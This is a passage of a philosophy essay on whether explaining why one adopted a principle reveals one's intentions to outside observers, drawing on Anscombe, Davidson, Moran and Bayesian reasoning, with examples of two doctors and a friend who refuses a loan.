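# Can an agent's justification reveal its intentions to outside observers?

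## What explaining a principle adds to citing it

An agent asked why it acted can cite a principle, naming the rule it claims to follow. It can also explain why it adopted that principle, telling the listener which aims or beliefs the principle serves. People who have heard the rule often press for the explanation because they assume it will show what the agent actually intends. Philosophers of mind and action ask whether that assumption is sound, and psychologists and computer scientists have tested parts of it.

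Suppose two doctors, Adler and Brandt, each explain why they told a patient about a tumour by saying, "I never withhold a diagnosis." Adler adopted the rule so that her patients can plan their lives, while Brandt adopted it to avoid lawsuits. On most days they act the same way, so an observer could follow them for a year without learning which doctor had which motive. Hearing them cite the rule lets an observer predict that a patient with a bad scan will be told, but not what either doctor would do if telling the patient no longer served the doctor's aim.

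*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for finding such days, using a definition of intention meant to fit artificial agents as well as people. In its first version, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were guaranteed to grow without it. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the loss of the car were guaranteed without it, but not if the money were. So Bob intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

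If a new law barred patients from suing over a withheld diagnosis, silence would protect Brandt just as well as disclosure, and he would have no reason left to sit through a painful conversation. Adler would still disclose diagnoses. If instead a patient could no longer plan because of dementia and had a son who was a litigator, Brandt would have a strong reason to disclose the diagnosis, but Adler's reason would no longer apply.

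Motives are often more mixed than this. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but who would keep her money if she stood to gain only one of the three. They therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would make not giving just as good if the whole set were guaranteed, provided that no smaller part of the set would do the same. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, doesn't count as intended. A doctor might likewise care about both her patients' plans and lawsuits, with either concern enough to make her speak. If the law changed, she would behave exactly as Adler does, so even the revealing cases do not always show an observer every aim that an agent has.

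Kant's ethics has a place for what the citation leaves out. A maxim, in Kant's sense, is the principle on which a person acts, and it has two parts: "I will do this action for this purpose." Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, complains that moral rules about actions alone cannot separate a firm that cuts pollution out of duty from one that does it for public relations. Olson's remedy is a logic with an operator, For, that takes an action and a purpose. In that notation the doctors' maxims are:

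- For(Does(adler, disclose), PatientsCanPlan)
- For(Does(brandt, disclose), NoLawsuits)

One of the logic's rules lets us infer from For(φ₁, φ₂) that φ₁ happens and the agent wills φ₂. It doesn't let us infer the purpose, φ₂, from φ₁. An agent that only cites a principle supplies φ₁ but not φ₂, while one that explains why it adopted the principle at least claims to supply φ₂.

### Intentions and reasons

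Philosophers use "intentional" in a wider sense than its everyday one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds to be about things. An intentional state is any mental state with that power, so Adler's belief that the scan shows a tumour is one, and so is her hope that it is small. An intention is one kind of intentional state, that of being committed to an action or aim.

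In *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005), the psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes intention from desire in three ways. People can desire anything but can intend only their own actions; intentions result from reasoning, while desires usually go into it; and an intention carries a commitment to act. Brandt wants a career without litigation, which depends partly on his patients and their lawyers, but he intends to disclose because that is up to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three forms of intention: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. Brandt and Adler both disclose intentionally, and both intend to disclose to the next patient, but they differ in the intention with which they do it.

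Reasons also come in different kinds. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is a consideration the agent acted on. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the agent acted, including facts the agent never considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates these with Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into thinking her unfaithful. Because she is innocent, there is no normative reason to kill her. Othello's motivating reason is that she has betrayed him, which is false. The explanatory reasons include the fact that he believes she betrayed him and the fact that he is jealous. He doesn't weigh these facts about himself when he decides, because he is thinking about Desdemona.

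Informed patients can plan their lives, which is as good a reason for Brandt's disclosures as for Adler's, but it isn't why Brandt makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a government that taxes sugary drinks either because the tax will reduce child obesity or because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The case for the tax is equally good either way. So a listener who has checked that a stated reason is good has yet to check whether the speaker acted on it.

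The other consequence is that an agent's reason may not itself be hidden. On an influential view that goes back to Donald Davidson, a reason is a pair of mental states: a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, and a belief that the action is of that kind. Jonathan Dancy objects that nobody could then act for a good reason, because good reasons are facts about the world, not mental states. If Dancy is right, any medical student could recite Adler's reason, which is that patients who know can plan. But an outsider still does not know that this consideration, and no other, moved her.

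### Two readings of "why did you adopt it?"

If asked the question, Adler could say, "Because patients who know what they have can plan," and the listener would learn why she thinks the rule is a good one. She could also say, "Because I trained under a consultant who told everybody everything," which explains how she came to believe in it. Both answers might be true, and in English she can answer the question with either.

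In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson name the two kinds of answer. A reason explanation gives the beliefs or desires on which the agent based the intention. A causal-history explanation gives whatever produced those reasons, such as upbringing, personality, culture or the immediate setting. If someone asks why Kim didn't vote, "She thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy" is a reason explanation, and "she is lazy" is a causal-history explanation. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, give a first-person example in which a woman explains why her desk is clean. She gives a reason if she says that tidiness helps her study, and a causal history if she says that she is compulsively neat or that her parents insisted on order.

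Two assumptions set reason explanations apart. The speaker assumes that the agent was aware of the reason and acted on it (subjectivity), and that the action makes sense given what the agent believed and wanted (rationality). Subjectivity provides a test, because a reason explanation becomes incoherent if the speaker adds that the agent was unaware of the reason. "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room, though she was not aware that he had" fails this test, whereas "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy, though she has no idea that she is" is coherent because laziness isn't given as Kim's reason.

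Some answers can be read as either a reason or a causal history. Suppose Adler answers, "My father's doctors never told him he was dying." She may mean that she saw what ignorance did to him and counts that harm in favour of disclosure. Or she may mean that the episode left her with a horror of medical secrecy that no argument would shift. The listener cannot tell from the words, and Adler may not be sure herself. Even a causal history can help someone who wants to know an agent's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that learning Othello acted out of jealousy gives an indication of his reason. Similarly, learning that Brandt adopted his rule the month after his hospital lost a lawsuit gives the listener a fairly strong hint, but the listener still has to infer his intention from it.

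People give more reasons when explaining their own intentional behaviour than when explaining someone else's. In the first of their six studies, Malle and colleagues asked 139 undergraduates to recall the last time they had tried to explain their own behaviour and the last time they had tried to explain someone else's, and coders classified the explanations. For intentional behaviour, participants averaged 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories when explaining themselves, compared with 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories when explaining others. The effect was medium-sized (d = 0.61).

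Knobe and Malle propose two causes for the difference, with different implications for outside observers. One is access, since people normally know their own reasons while others have to guess. The other is impression management, since reasons make a person look like a rational chooser and most people like to look that way. Access would make reason explanations informative, but impression management would make them common whether or not they were informative. The sixth study suggests that this happens. Observers who were trying to shape an audience's impression of the person whose actions they were explaining gave 1.81 reasons on average, compared with 1.04 for comparable observers without that goal and 1.79 for people explaining their own actions. Giving many reasons therefore doesn't prove that people know why they acted, and Knobe and Malle write only that actors "typically know (or believe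 they know)" this.

### The argument from explanation to intention

The problem of other minds underlies all this. It is the problem of how anyone can know what another person thinks or feels, or that the other thinks and feels at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, many philosophers trace it to an asymmetry: I mostly know my own thoughts without inference, but I know yours only through what you do and say. A. J. Ayer argued that even telepathy would not help, since any experience I have is mine and not yours. Anita Avramides distinguishes "thick" doubt, the sceptic's worry that everybody else might be an automaton, from "thin" doubt, the everyday worry that I may be wrong about what a particular person has in mind. The doctors raise only thin doubt, because the question is what Brandt wants from his rule, not whether he has a mind. Dan Zahavi adds that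 in ordinary life people also want to know why others think as they do, and the natural way to find out is to ask. Some philosophers, including Anil Gomes, hold that such testimony can be a basic source of knowledge about other minds.

The hope that an explanation of adoption will settle the thin doubt rests on an argument. What follows is a reconstruction, and not a quotation from any one philosopher:

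1. An intention includes the reason for which the agent holds the principle.
2. An explanation of adoption states that reason.
3. Observers can hear or read statements.
4. So, when an agent explains why it adopted a principle, its intention becomes observable.

Christine Korsgaard, Kieran Setiya and others support Premise 1. They hold that when people act for reasons, those reasons are part of the intention itself, as the purpose is part of a Kantian maxim. Neil Sinhababu disagrees. The technical sense of "motivating reason" also poses a problem for the premise, because it excludes goals and intentions. For example, Adler's goal is for her patients to plan, while her motivating reason is that informed patients can plan. A defender of the argument could make the weaker claim that the reason always accompanies the intention without being part of it. This would make little difference to the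 listener, who wants to know Brandt's aim.

The premises support the conclusion less well than they appear to. Hearing a man say that his kitchen is on fire is different from seeing the fire. A statement reveals its subject to others only if the subject exists, the statement depends on it, and the audience can tell that it does. The argument can fail on any of these conditions.

There may be no mental state of the kind Premise 1 assumes, an intention with a reason inside it. Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe doubt that intention is a mental state at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Thompson takes intending to be a way of already being in the course of an action. Or Brandt may have picked up his rule in medical school and never held it for any particular reason, in which case his later explanation would not describe a reason he had held.

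The explanation may not depend on the state. According to Premise 2, an explanation of adoption states the agent's reason, but we can safely say only that it purports to. Piper (2017), in *Justifying Oneself*, analyses self-justification as the defence of a commitment against a challenge. Its goal is acceptance, on a scale from "faultless" down to "not entirely daft", and a speaker can win acceptance with sound arguments or rhetorical tricks. Piper does not think that people who justify themselves are generally dishonest or closed-minded; often they have excellent reasons and give them. But a self-justification can win acceptance without being accurate, and experiments on rationalisation are meant to show that the speaker may not notice the inaccuracy.

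Finally, observers may be unable to tell whether a stated reason is the real one. Suppose that Brandt has a settled aim and knows what it is. Asked why he adopted the rule, he can still say, "So that my patients can plan their lives." This is a good reason, it fits everything he has done so far, and listeners will like it better than the truth. Adler gives the same reason and means it. The answer helps a listener tell the two doctors apart only to the extent that one was more likely than the other to give it, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio.

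## The view that giving reasons expresses intention

Some philosophers, most of them influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe, think that someone who says why she is acting does more than report a state inside her. By answering, she may be laying out what she is doing, making up her mind or giving her word, and her answer can help make it true that she has the intention. These philosophers think that weighing an answer by its likelihood ratio misdescribes what people do when they give reasons, because it treats the answer as a sign of something else, as a doctor treats a rash.

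Suppose Ben asks his friend Clara to lend him £500, and she replies, "I never lend money to friends." When he asks why, she says, "Because debts ruin friendships." If giving a reason is only a report, Ben has learnt only that Clara claims to have this motive. The philosophers discussed in this section think he has gained more, although they disagree about what.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with statements about the future. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) gives the example of a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." If we ask why and she says that she has failed every other exam in the course, she was making a prediction and has given her evidence. If she says that she wants to annoy her parents, she was expressing an intention and has told us what attracts her about failing. Anscombe thinks introspection doesn't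 help explain the difference between these two uses of the same words. She explains it by the kind of justification the speaker would offer. So the student's second answer both supports her statement and shows that it expressed an intention.

Anscombe similarly holds that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which an answer gives the agent's reason for acting. In a passage reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, she admits that this explains little, because asking which sense of "Why?" she means is the same as asking what a reason for acting is. She therefore examines the answers people give to find which ones show that the question doesn't apply.

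The question "Why?" does not apply when the agent answers, "I was not aware I was doing that." A man sawing a plank may not know that it is Smith's plank. His one action is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under the description "sawing Smith's plank." The question also does not apply if the agent knows what is happening only because she observes it. Speaks imagines a woman in physical therapy who watches in a mirror as a machine moves her arm in circles. Someone who says she knocked a cup off the table because a face at the window made her jump gives a cause of what happened, not a reason for doing it.

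With other answers, the agent accepts the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she can mention something in the future ("To end the war"), interpret the action ("Out of curiosity"), or mention a past good or harm that she is responding to ("They attacked us first"). She can even say "No reason," which concedes that the question was fair. Clara accepts the question both times. When she gives her rule, she interprets the refusal as an instance of a general type, and when she gives her explanation, she names a harm she wants to prevent.

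In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source and told him so, and the people who live there are party chiefs engaged in exterminating the Jews. If asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he would say he is operating the pump. If asked why he is doing that, he would say he is topping up the water supply, and if asked why again, that he is poisoning the inhabitants. Each answer gives the intention with which he does the thing before it, and the last gives the intention behind the whole series. Asked once more, he might say that good men will then come to power. The pump is also clicking out a rhythm and his arm is casting a shadow on a rockery, but these don't belong in the series because, if asked about them, he would say he hadn't noticed.

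The man is moving his arm because he is pumping, and each description in the series is joined to the next by this "because", not merely by "and". Thompson (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, points out that we ask about the series in the opposite order from the man's reasoning, which starts with the end he wants and works back to the pump handle. We can go on asking what he wants something for until he says what he finds desirable about it.

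This order holds among the things the man is doing, so it isn't only in his mind. Anyone passing can see that he is pumping, but they may need him to tell them about the poison. Clara's explanation helps Ben in the same way. From the rule alone, he knew that she would refuse any friend. Now he also knows her stated purpose in keeping the rule, and he can use this to challenge her. Anscombe holds that nobody can do something in order to achieve a result while accepting that the result won't happen if they do it. If Ben convinces Clara that turning him down will end their friendship, she can still turn him down, but no longer in order to keep him as a friend.

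### Knowledge without observation

Ben could study Clara's conduct and work out the order for himself, but Anscombe thinks he has reason to ask her because she knows it in a way that he doesn't. People usually know whether their knees are bent without relying on a tingle as evidence. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, traces this example to Ludwig Wittgenstein, Anscombe's teacher, and explains that she calls it knowledge because the person can be wrong, so knowing differs from merely thinking that one knows. Anscombe thinks people also have this kind of knowledge of what they are intentionally doing.

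She illustrates the difference with a shopping list. A man shops with a list that says "butter," and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter" for the margarine, the mistake is in the notes. Most reports are like the detective's notes in that they are wrong if they don't match the facts. But if Clara says she won't lend to friends and then lends to one, the mistake may lie in what she did.

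Some philosophers suspect that an agent knows what she is doing by observing herself, through sensations in her muscles and joints. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe’s Intention §32ff*, replies that a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she lifts her hand, whereas feedback from the body takes roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain once a movement has begun. Newstead adds that an agent's knowledge also determines which descriptions her action is intentional under, because these are the descriptions under which she would give her purpose.

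Speaks is less convinced, because a man making ten carbon copies at once may not know whether he has succeeded until he checks, yet if he has, he made them intentionally. One repair, which Speaks takes from Kieran Setiya, is to require only that someone who acts intentionally believes she is doing something, even if it isn't the action we are asking about. Speaks also thinks Anscombe's followers may have the order of explanation backwards. If I know without looking that I am walking to the refrigerator, this is surely because I am doing it intentionally. I think he is right about that. Clara would still be an unusually good person to ask about her reasons, but her knowledge of them would be a result of her intention, not part of what it is to have it.

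### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran offers a different explanation of why agents don't need to observe themselves. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky rather than examine your own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because you answer a question about your belief by answering a question about the world. Moran extends the idea to intention. To say what she intends to do about Ben's request, Clara thinks about what to do, and once she has decided, she normally has the intention without taking a further step.

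Victoria McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007), retells Moran's thought experiment about a woman who inwardly sees all her own attitudes with perfect accuracy but can only watch them come and go. She would know her mind as a telepath might know someone else's, and we would think something had gone badly wrong with her. So when we let people speak for their own minds, we must be relying on something besides the accuracy of their reports. In Moran's words, which McGeer quotes, what a person thinks about something "is his business." Someone who says, "I guess I am a bit angry with her, given what I just did," may well be right, but he is speaking about himself as anyone else might.

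Parrott draws a related conclusion about listeners in *Expressing First-Person Authority*. We normally take people's word about their intentions, but not as we take an expert's word about engines. Parrott attributes this difference to the speaker's agency rather than to her having better evidence.

Moran also argues against treating everything people say about themselves as mere evidence. A therapist may treat what a client says about his grandmother's death as one more piece of behaviour to interpret, which can be sensible for one troubled person. But the client's words are useful to the therapist partly because the client means them. If the client also treated everything he said as a symptom, including his expressions of doubt, nobody would be committed to what the words say, and it would be hard to say what they were symptoms of. If Moran is right, an observer can calculate likelihood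 ratios for Clara's statements only because people can, in general, say what they think. This is a good reply to someone who distrusts all self-description, but it doesn't help Ben decide whether to believe this particular answer.

Moran's view has the odd consequence that asking someone to justify a principle can change her reason for holding it. Suppose Clara picked up her rule from her mother and never thought about it. When Ben asks why she has it, she considers whether debts ruin friendships, decides they do, and concludes that this is a good reason not to lend. She now holds the rule for that reason. Her explanation to Ben is true, but it might not have been true before he asked.

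Critics have complained that this makes people sound too deliberate. Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, denies that his picture of deliberation is intellectualist in any objectionable way. McGeer complains more specifically that deciding what to think or want often leaves much work to do.

### Living up to an explanation

A trainee pilot may know that she should trust her instruments over her sense of balance, but find this hard under stress. McGeer thinks it sensible for her to rely on warning buzzers or an attentive co-pilot. Moran thinks that someone who produces an attitude in herself by such outside means has inflicted it on herself, even if she did it for good reasons. McGeer thinks Moran's standard is too high for human beings, and she takes her counterexample from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. The Reverend Farebrother loves Mary Garth, but he has pleaded the cause of a weaker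 man, Fred Vincy, who also wants to marry her. When Fred goes back to gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. Instead he warns Fred and tells him about the temptation, so that Fred can help keep him honest. Farebrother hasn't simply reasoned his way to a settled will, but McGeer thinks we should admire him anyway.

McGeer holds that people who describe their own attitudes take on a responsibility to make their words and deeds fit together. If they don't fit, other people can object, and the speaker can put things right by retracting what she said, apologising, offering an excuse or changing her behaviour. Being able to do this preserves her authority, even if her original description was inaccurate. McGeer also notes that to overturn someone's word about herself, a challenger needs behaviour that counts strongly against it and some account of how she came to be wrong.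 Whether Clara's explanation of the rule to Ben is a good guide to her intentions will therefore depend partly on what she does over the next few years.

Robert Brandom extends the idea of commitment to everything people assert. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts something commits herself to what follows from it, takes on a duty to defend it if challenged, and allows others to rely on it in their own reasoning. Her listeners keep score of her commitments and whether she is entitled to them. Brandom also treats intentions as commitments to act.

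The score can include things the speaker has never considered. *Self Knowledge and Resentment* makes a similar point about belief. If I believe that there is a table in front of me, I ought also to believe that I will hurt myself if I run into it hard, whether or not this has crossed my mind. Unlike an urge or a tendency, a commitment is something I can fail to live up to, even often, and still have.

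This gives the clearest account of what Ben gains. By citing her rule, Clara commits herself to refusing loans to other friends. By saying that debts ruin friendships, she also commits herself to not borrowing from friends, and she gives up one ground for refusing them gifts. If she guarantees another friend's mortgage, she will have to explain why that is different. The rule alone has none of these further consequences. If she asks Ben for a loan next spring, he can fairly say that she is contradicting herself, whereas if she had only cited the rule, she could reply that it covers only lending. Ben doesn't need to know whether she told him the truth about why she adopted the rule, because he is holding her to what she said.

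### Liars, self-deceivers and cats

A liar can make all the same commitments as an honest speaker. Suppose Clara is just mean with money and knows it, and her talk of friendship is a pretext, as Brandt's talk of his patients' plans could be. Ben can't tell from her commitments alone that she is lying. Anscombe says that "I was not aware I was doing that" is a claim and not a proof, and she separates two ways in which a statement of intention can be false: the speaker may be lying, or she may fail to carry out the intention. This distinction requires that the liar's words misrepresent something about her.

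Anscombe's followers can reply that the liar's real intention lies in what he is doing, not in a private inner act. Anscombe scorned the idea that a bomber could avoid intending to kill civilians by telling himself that he was aiming at something else. A person can't choose her intentions by choosing how to describe them, and some descriptions of an action are too obvious to deny credibly. But this reply helps less when the conduct fits more than one intention. The man at the pump may say that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, but his arm moves just as it would if he wanted the chiefs dead. On Anscombe's account, his answer means that he isn't poisoning them intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers say that he is, though he doesn't intend their deaths. Either way, we need to know whether his answer is true, and we may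 not be able to learn that by watching him pump.

A defender of Brandom or McGeer can point out that lying has consequences for the liar. Clara will look bad if she refuses a friend a gift or asks one for a loan, so she has a reason to behave as though her explanation were true, and Ben may care more about that than about her motives. But a clever liar will choose an explanation whose commitments are easy for her to meet. If Clara never borrows and nobody ever asks her for gifts, she can keep up her pretext without changing how she behaves. So the reply shows that observers can hold a speaker to her explanation, but not that they can learn her intention from it.

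Self-deception is harder for these philosophers to handle, because the speaker is sincere. Suppose Clara believes she is refusing in order to protect her friendships, but would find another reason if this one disappeared. Speaks uses self-deception as a counterexample to the claim that people who act intentionally know why they do so, and writes, "I don't see a way around this." *Intention* allows that someone can answer, "I don't know why I did it," without rejecting the question. But a self-deceived person gives a wrong reason instead of saying she doesn't know.

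The essay *First-Personal Self-Knowledge* replies that some attitudes are commitments, which a person takes on by judging that there are reasons for them, and others are dispositions to behave in certain ways. Self-deception is then a conflict between the two. Clara is committed to protecting her friendships, so she speaks truly about that, but she is also disposed to hang on to her money. This view preserves her authority, but only over her commitments. If Ben wants to know how she will respond when he asks for a gift, he needs to know about her disposition.

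*Elusive reasons* (2003) argues that research in social psychology creates a gap of this kind, in which people shape their own attitudes but lack authority when they describe them. McGeer thinks that skill in reasoning can make matters worse, because people can argue themselves into deep self-deception. Her remedy depends on friends who notice the mismatch and a speaker who is willing to listen. Over several years this might bring Clara's conduct into line with her explanation, but it would do so by changing her and would not settle what moved her when she first turned Ben down. Donald Davidson's causal objection applies here, because someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action without doing it for that reason.

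Animals and infants raise the opposite problem, because they seem to have intentions but give no reasons. A cat stalking a bird is trying to catch it, and Anscombe agrees that animals can intend things. She replies that "intentional" refers to a way of describing events. The cat keeps low because it is stalking, and it is stalking to catch the bird, so its movements are ordered as means to ends even though it can't tell us about them. An infant reaching past one toy to get another can be described in the same way.

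That seems right, but it weakens the view. In *Actions and questions*, O’Brien calls Anscombe's approach "strikingly social" because it starts with a question that one person asks another. If the cat has an intention without being able to take part in that exchange, then having an intention can't consist in giving reasons, or even in being able to give them. Clara, too, might have intentions that she leaves out of her answers. A defender can still say that people who have learnt to give reasons can form intentions that the cat cannot, and adopting a principle because debts ruin friendships is a plausible example. I think this more modest version of the view is the one to keep. It allows explanations to express and shape some intentions without making every intention depend on them.

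### Explaining an earlier intention

Clara can answer Ben's question about why she *has* the rule by thinking about lending and friendship, but to say why she *adopted* it, she has to remember. Teichman leaves the past-tense question aside because it brings in the further concept of memory. Anscombe describes a man who directs a building project without seeing it, and who knows what is going up because he is giving the orders. Giving orders now would not help him answer a question about a house he put up ten years ago. Similarly, Clara can't settle what her rule was for when she was twenty-two by deciding what it is for today.

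Perhaps the two questions are not so separate, because Clara has kept the rule the whole time. A man halfway across a road can say what he has been doing for the last ten seconds as well as what he is doing now, because it is all one action. Michael Thompson thinks that intending is a way of already being in the course of an action. If he is right, Clara's present answer might cover the earlier years too. But an aim can change while the action continues. The man at the pump might have started work for his wages and heard about the poison an hour later. If he then decided that he wanted the chiefs dead, "I'm poisoning them" would be true of what he is doing now but not of his first hour, even though he never stopped pumping.

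So a commitment made now cannot by itself reveal an earlier intention, because it doesn't guarantee that the speaker remembers the intention correctly or describes it honestly. Her explanation can still help an observer investigate. Once Clara has said that she wanted to protect her friendships, Ben knows to ask whether she used to borrow from friends and whether she gave them money when they needed it. He might not have thought to ask either question if she had only told him the rule.

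How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. If Ben is wondering whether to ask Clara for help with his rent, he mostly needs to know what she is committed to now. But a court deciding whether an employer adopted a rule to keep out older workers needs to know the employer's original reason, even if the employer has since found a good purpose for the rule and is sincerely committed to it.

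## The view that a justification is fallible evidence of a hidden cause

The court in that case has to treat the employer's testimony as a clue to what produced the rule. Many philosophers think about all motives this way. They hold that a motive is one of the causes of an agent's actions, and that outsiders, who can't see it, must infer it from its effects. When an agent explains herself, her words may be one of those effects, or she may be saying what someone with a better motive would say. Anscombe's followers reject this view when they object to treating an agent's answer as a symptom.

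### Davidson on "because"

When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" explains his kneeling by citing a cause of it. Some thought that a reason explains an action by justifying it, so the explanation did not need to mention causes.

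Davidson argued that showing an agent had beliefs and attitudes that made an action reasonable is not enough to show why he did it. *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* (Speaks, 2004) reproduces the central passage. A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, "yet this reason not be the reason why he did it." He must also have acted because he had the reason. Philosophers can include this "because" in their notion of justification, but then they have to explain it, and Davidson saw no real alternative to a causal explanation.

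Suppose Brandt believes that informed patients can plan their lives, and is glad when they do, but adopted the rule because of lawsuits. He has both parts of Adler's reason, the belief and the favourable attitude. If a patient asks why he adopted the rule and he replies, "Informed patients can plan, and I'm all for that," his answer is true but still a pretext. The patient could confirm that the reason is a good one, that Brandt believes it and that he cares about it, without finding out whether it played any part in his decision.

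Davidson's favourable attitudes include moral views and social conventions as well as desires. So "I never withhold a diagnosis," together with the belief that this patient has a diagnosis, gives a complete reason for telling her. It may be the true reason in both doctors' cases. The lawsuits are Brandt's reason for adopting the rule. When agents cite a principle, they claim that it led to the action, and when they explain why they adopted the principle, they claim that some aim led them to it. They can be right about one and wrong about the other.

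Treating motives as causes also explains why the cases in which nobody can sue are so revealing. A causal claim implies something about what would have happened without the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Othello would not have killed Desdemona if he had not cared about his reputation, whatever he believed about her.

Asking what would have happened otherwise is an imperfect test, because a motive can cause an action without being the agent's reason for it. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. His desire and belief cause the movement, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Brandt might likewise be so nervous about lawsuits that he blurts out a diagnosis. He would have kept quiet without the threat, so an observer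 who relied on the test alone would wrongly conclude that he spoke to protect himself. Davidson therefore claimed only that when someone acts for a reason, that reason causes the action. Philosophers still disagree about what it takes for a reason to cause an action "in the right way."

One traditional objection to Davidson was that giving a reason merely redescribes the action, whereas causation needs two events. He replied that redescribing a patient's pain as the pain caused by the dentist's drilling doesn't make the pain and the drilling one event. He had more trouble with self-knowledge. People usually say why they acted without consulting any evidence, and it is hard to see how they could know about causes that way. Davidson allowed that evidence occasionally shows people to be wrong about their reasons, but otherwise argued only that nobody had proved such knowledge impossible. Speaks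 complains that this doesn't explain how such knowledge is possible. The complaint matters to outsiders too, because Brandt's word about his motive is weak evidence if he can't tell which of his reasons moved him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal theory as possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action, but it has serious opponents. George Wilson, for example, treats doing something with a further intention as a basic kind of purposiveness, distinct from causation by a mental state. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru concedes that Wilson and others have met Davidson's challenge, but defends the causal theory on different grounds. People often do what they have reason to do, which Capraru thinks would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons didn't cause their actions. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that to explain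 why an agent acts on one reason rather than another, Davidson also needs the idea that some reasons move us more strongly than others, and that his opponents can use this idea too.

An observer of the two doctors can leave much of this dispute unsettled. Both sides accept that Brandt could have had two reasons and acted on only one. Whether or not the "because" is causal, his sincere approval of a reason doesn't show that he acted on it.

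### Inferring a motive from behaviour

Philosophers developed two well-known inferences to answer the sceptic who asks whether other people have minds at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers used to pay little or no attention to whether such an answer would also help with everyday doubts about what someone is thinking. The inferences apply rather differently to the case of the doctors than to the sceptic's question.

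John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people have feelings. He knew from his own case that bodily conditions give rise to feelings and that feelings give rise to outward acts, and he saw that other people have bodies like his and act as he does. A stated reason can be treated as one of these outward acts. A listener might reason, "When I say I'm doing something for a patient's sake, I usually am. Adler says she is, so she probably is."

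Critics object that this inference generalises from a single case. Philosophy Talk compares it to seeing a box of Kleenex on the front seat of one car and inferring that each of the two hundred similar cars on the freeway has one too. A. J. Ayer replied that a person has observed many links between feelings and behaviour in his own life. But those links all come from one life, so somebody else who behaves the same way may not have the same feelings.

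This objection is even more damaging when the question is about motives. A listener who argues faithfully from his own case will take Brandt at his word if he is honest himself, and suspect Adler if he is cynical. He also has to assume that like effects have like causes, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on other minds calls dubious. Adler and Brandt are a counterexample, since they can utter the same sentence from different motives. Alec Hyslop's repair is to argue from causes to effects, on the grounds that other people's brains are like mine and so probably produce minds like mine. That may be enough to answer the sceptic, but it shows only that Brandt has the sorts of motives people have, which include wanting to avoid lawsuits.

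The other inference is to the best explanation. Scientists believe in electrons, which they can't see, because electrons explain what they observe, and on this view we believe in other minds because minds explain behaviour. Robert Pargetter considers some rival explanations, such as that God controls other people like puppets or that I am the only person whose behaviour has mental causes. These are so far-fetched that other minds are easily the better explanation.

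In this inference, the listener treats Brandt's statement about his motive as something to be explained, without first assuming that it is true. She has to weigh "He said it because it's true" against "He said it because patients like to hear it," which is also plausible. Andrew Melnyk argues that behaviour supports belief in other minds only if we add what we know from our own case, and something similar seems true here. A listener who has given a noble reason for her own selfish decision will know which rival explanations to take seriously, but she still needs to know how much weight to give Brandt's statement.

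### How much an explanation should count

Bayes' theorem gives an answer. The probability of a hypothesis H₁ after learning evidence E is P(E|H₁) × P(H₁) ÷ P(E), and the same formula holds for a rival, H₂. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, however impressive the evidence sounds.

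Suppose a hospital inspector interviews one of the two doctors without knowing which. H₁ is that the doctor adopted the rule so that patients can plan, and H₂ is that the doctor adopted it to avoid lawsuits. The inspector starts with even odds. The probabilities in the table are made up for illustration.

| What the inspector learns | Probability under H₁ | Probability under H₂ | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
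|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor cites the rule | Same as under H₂ | Same as under H₁ | 1 | 1 to 1 |
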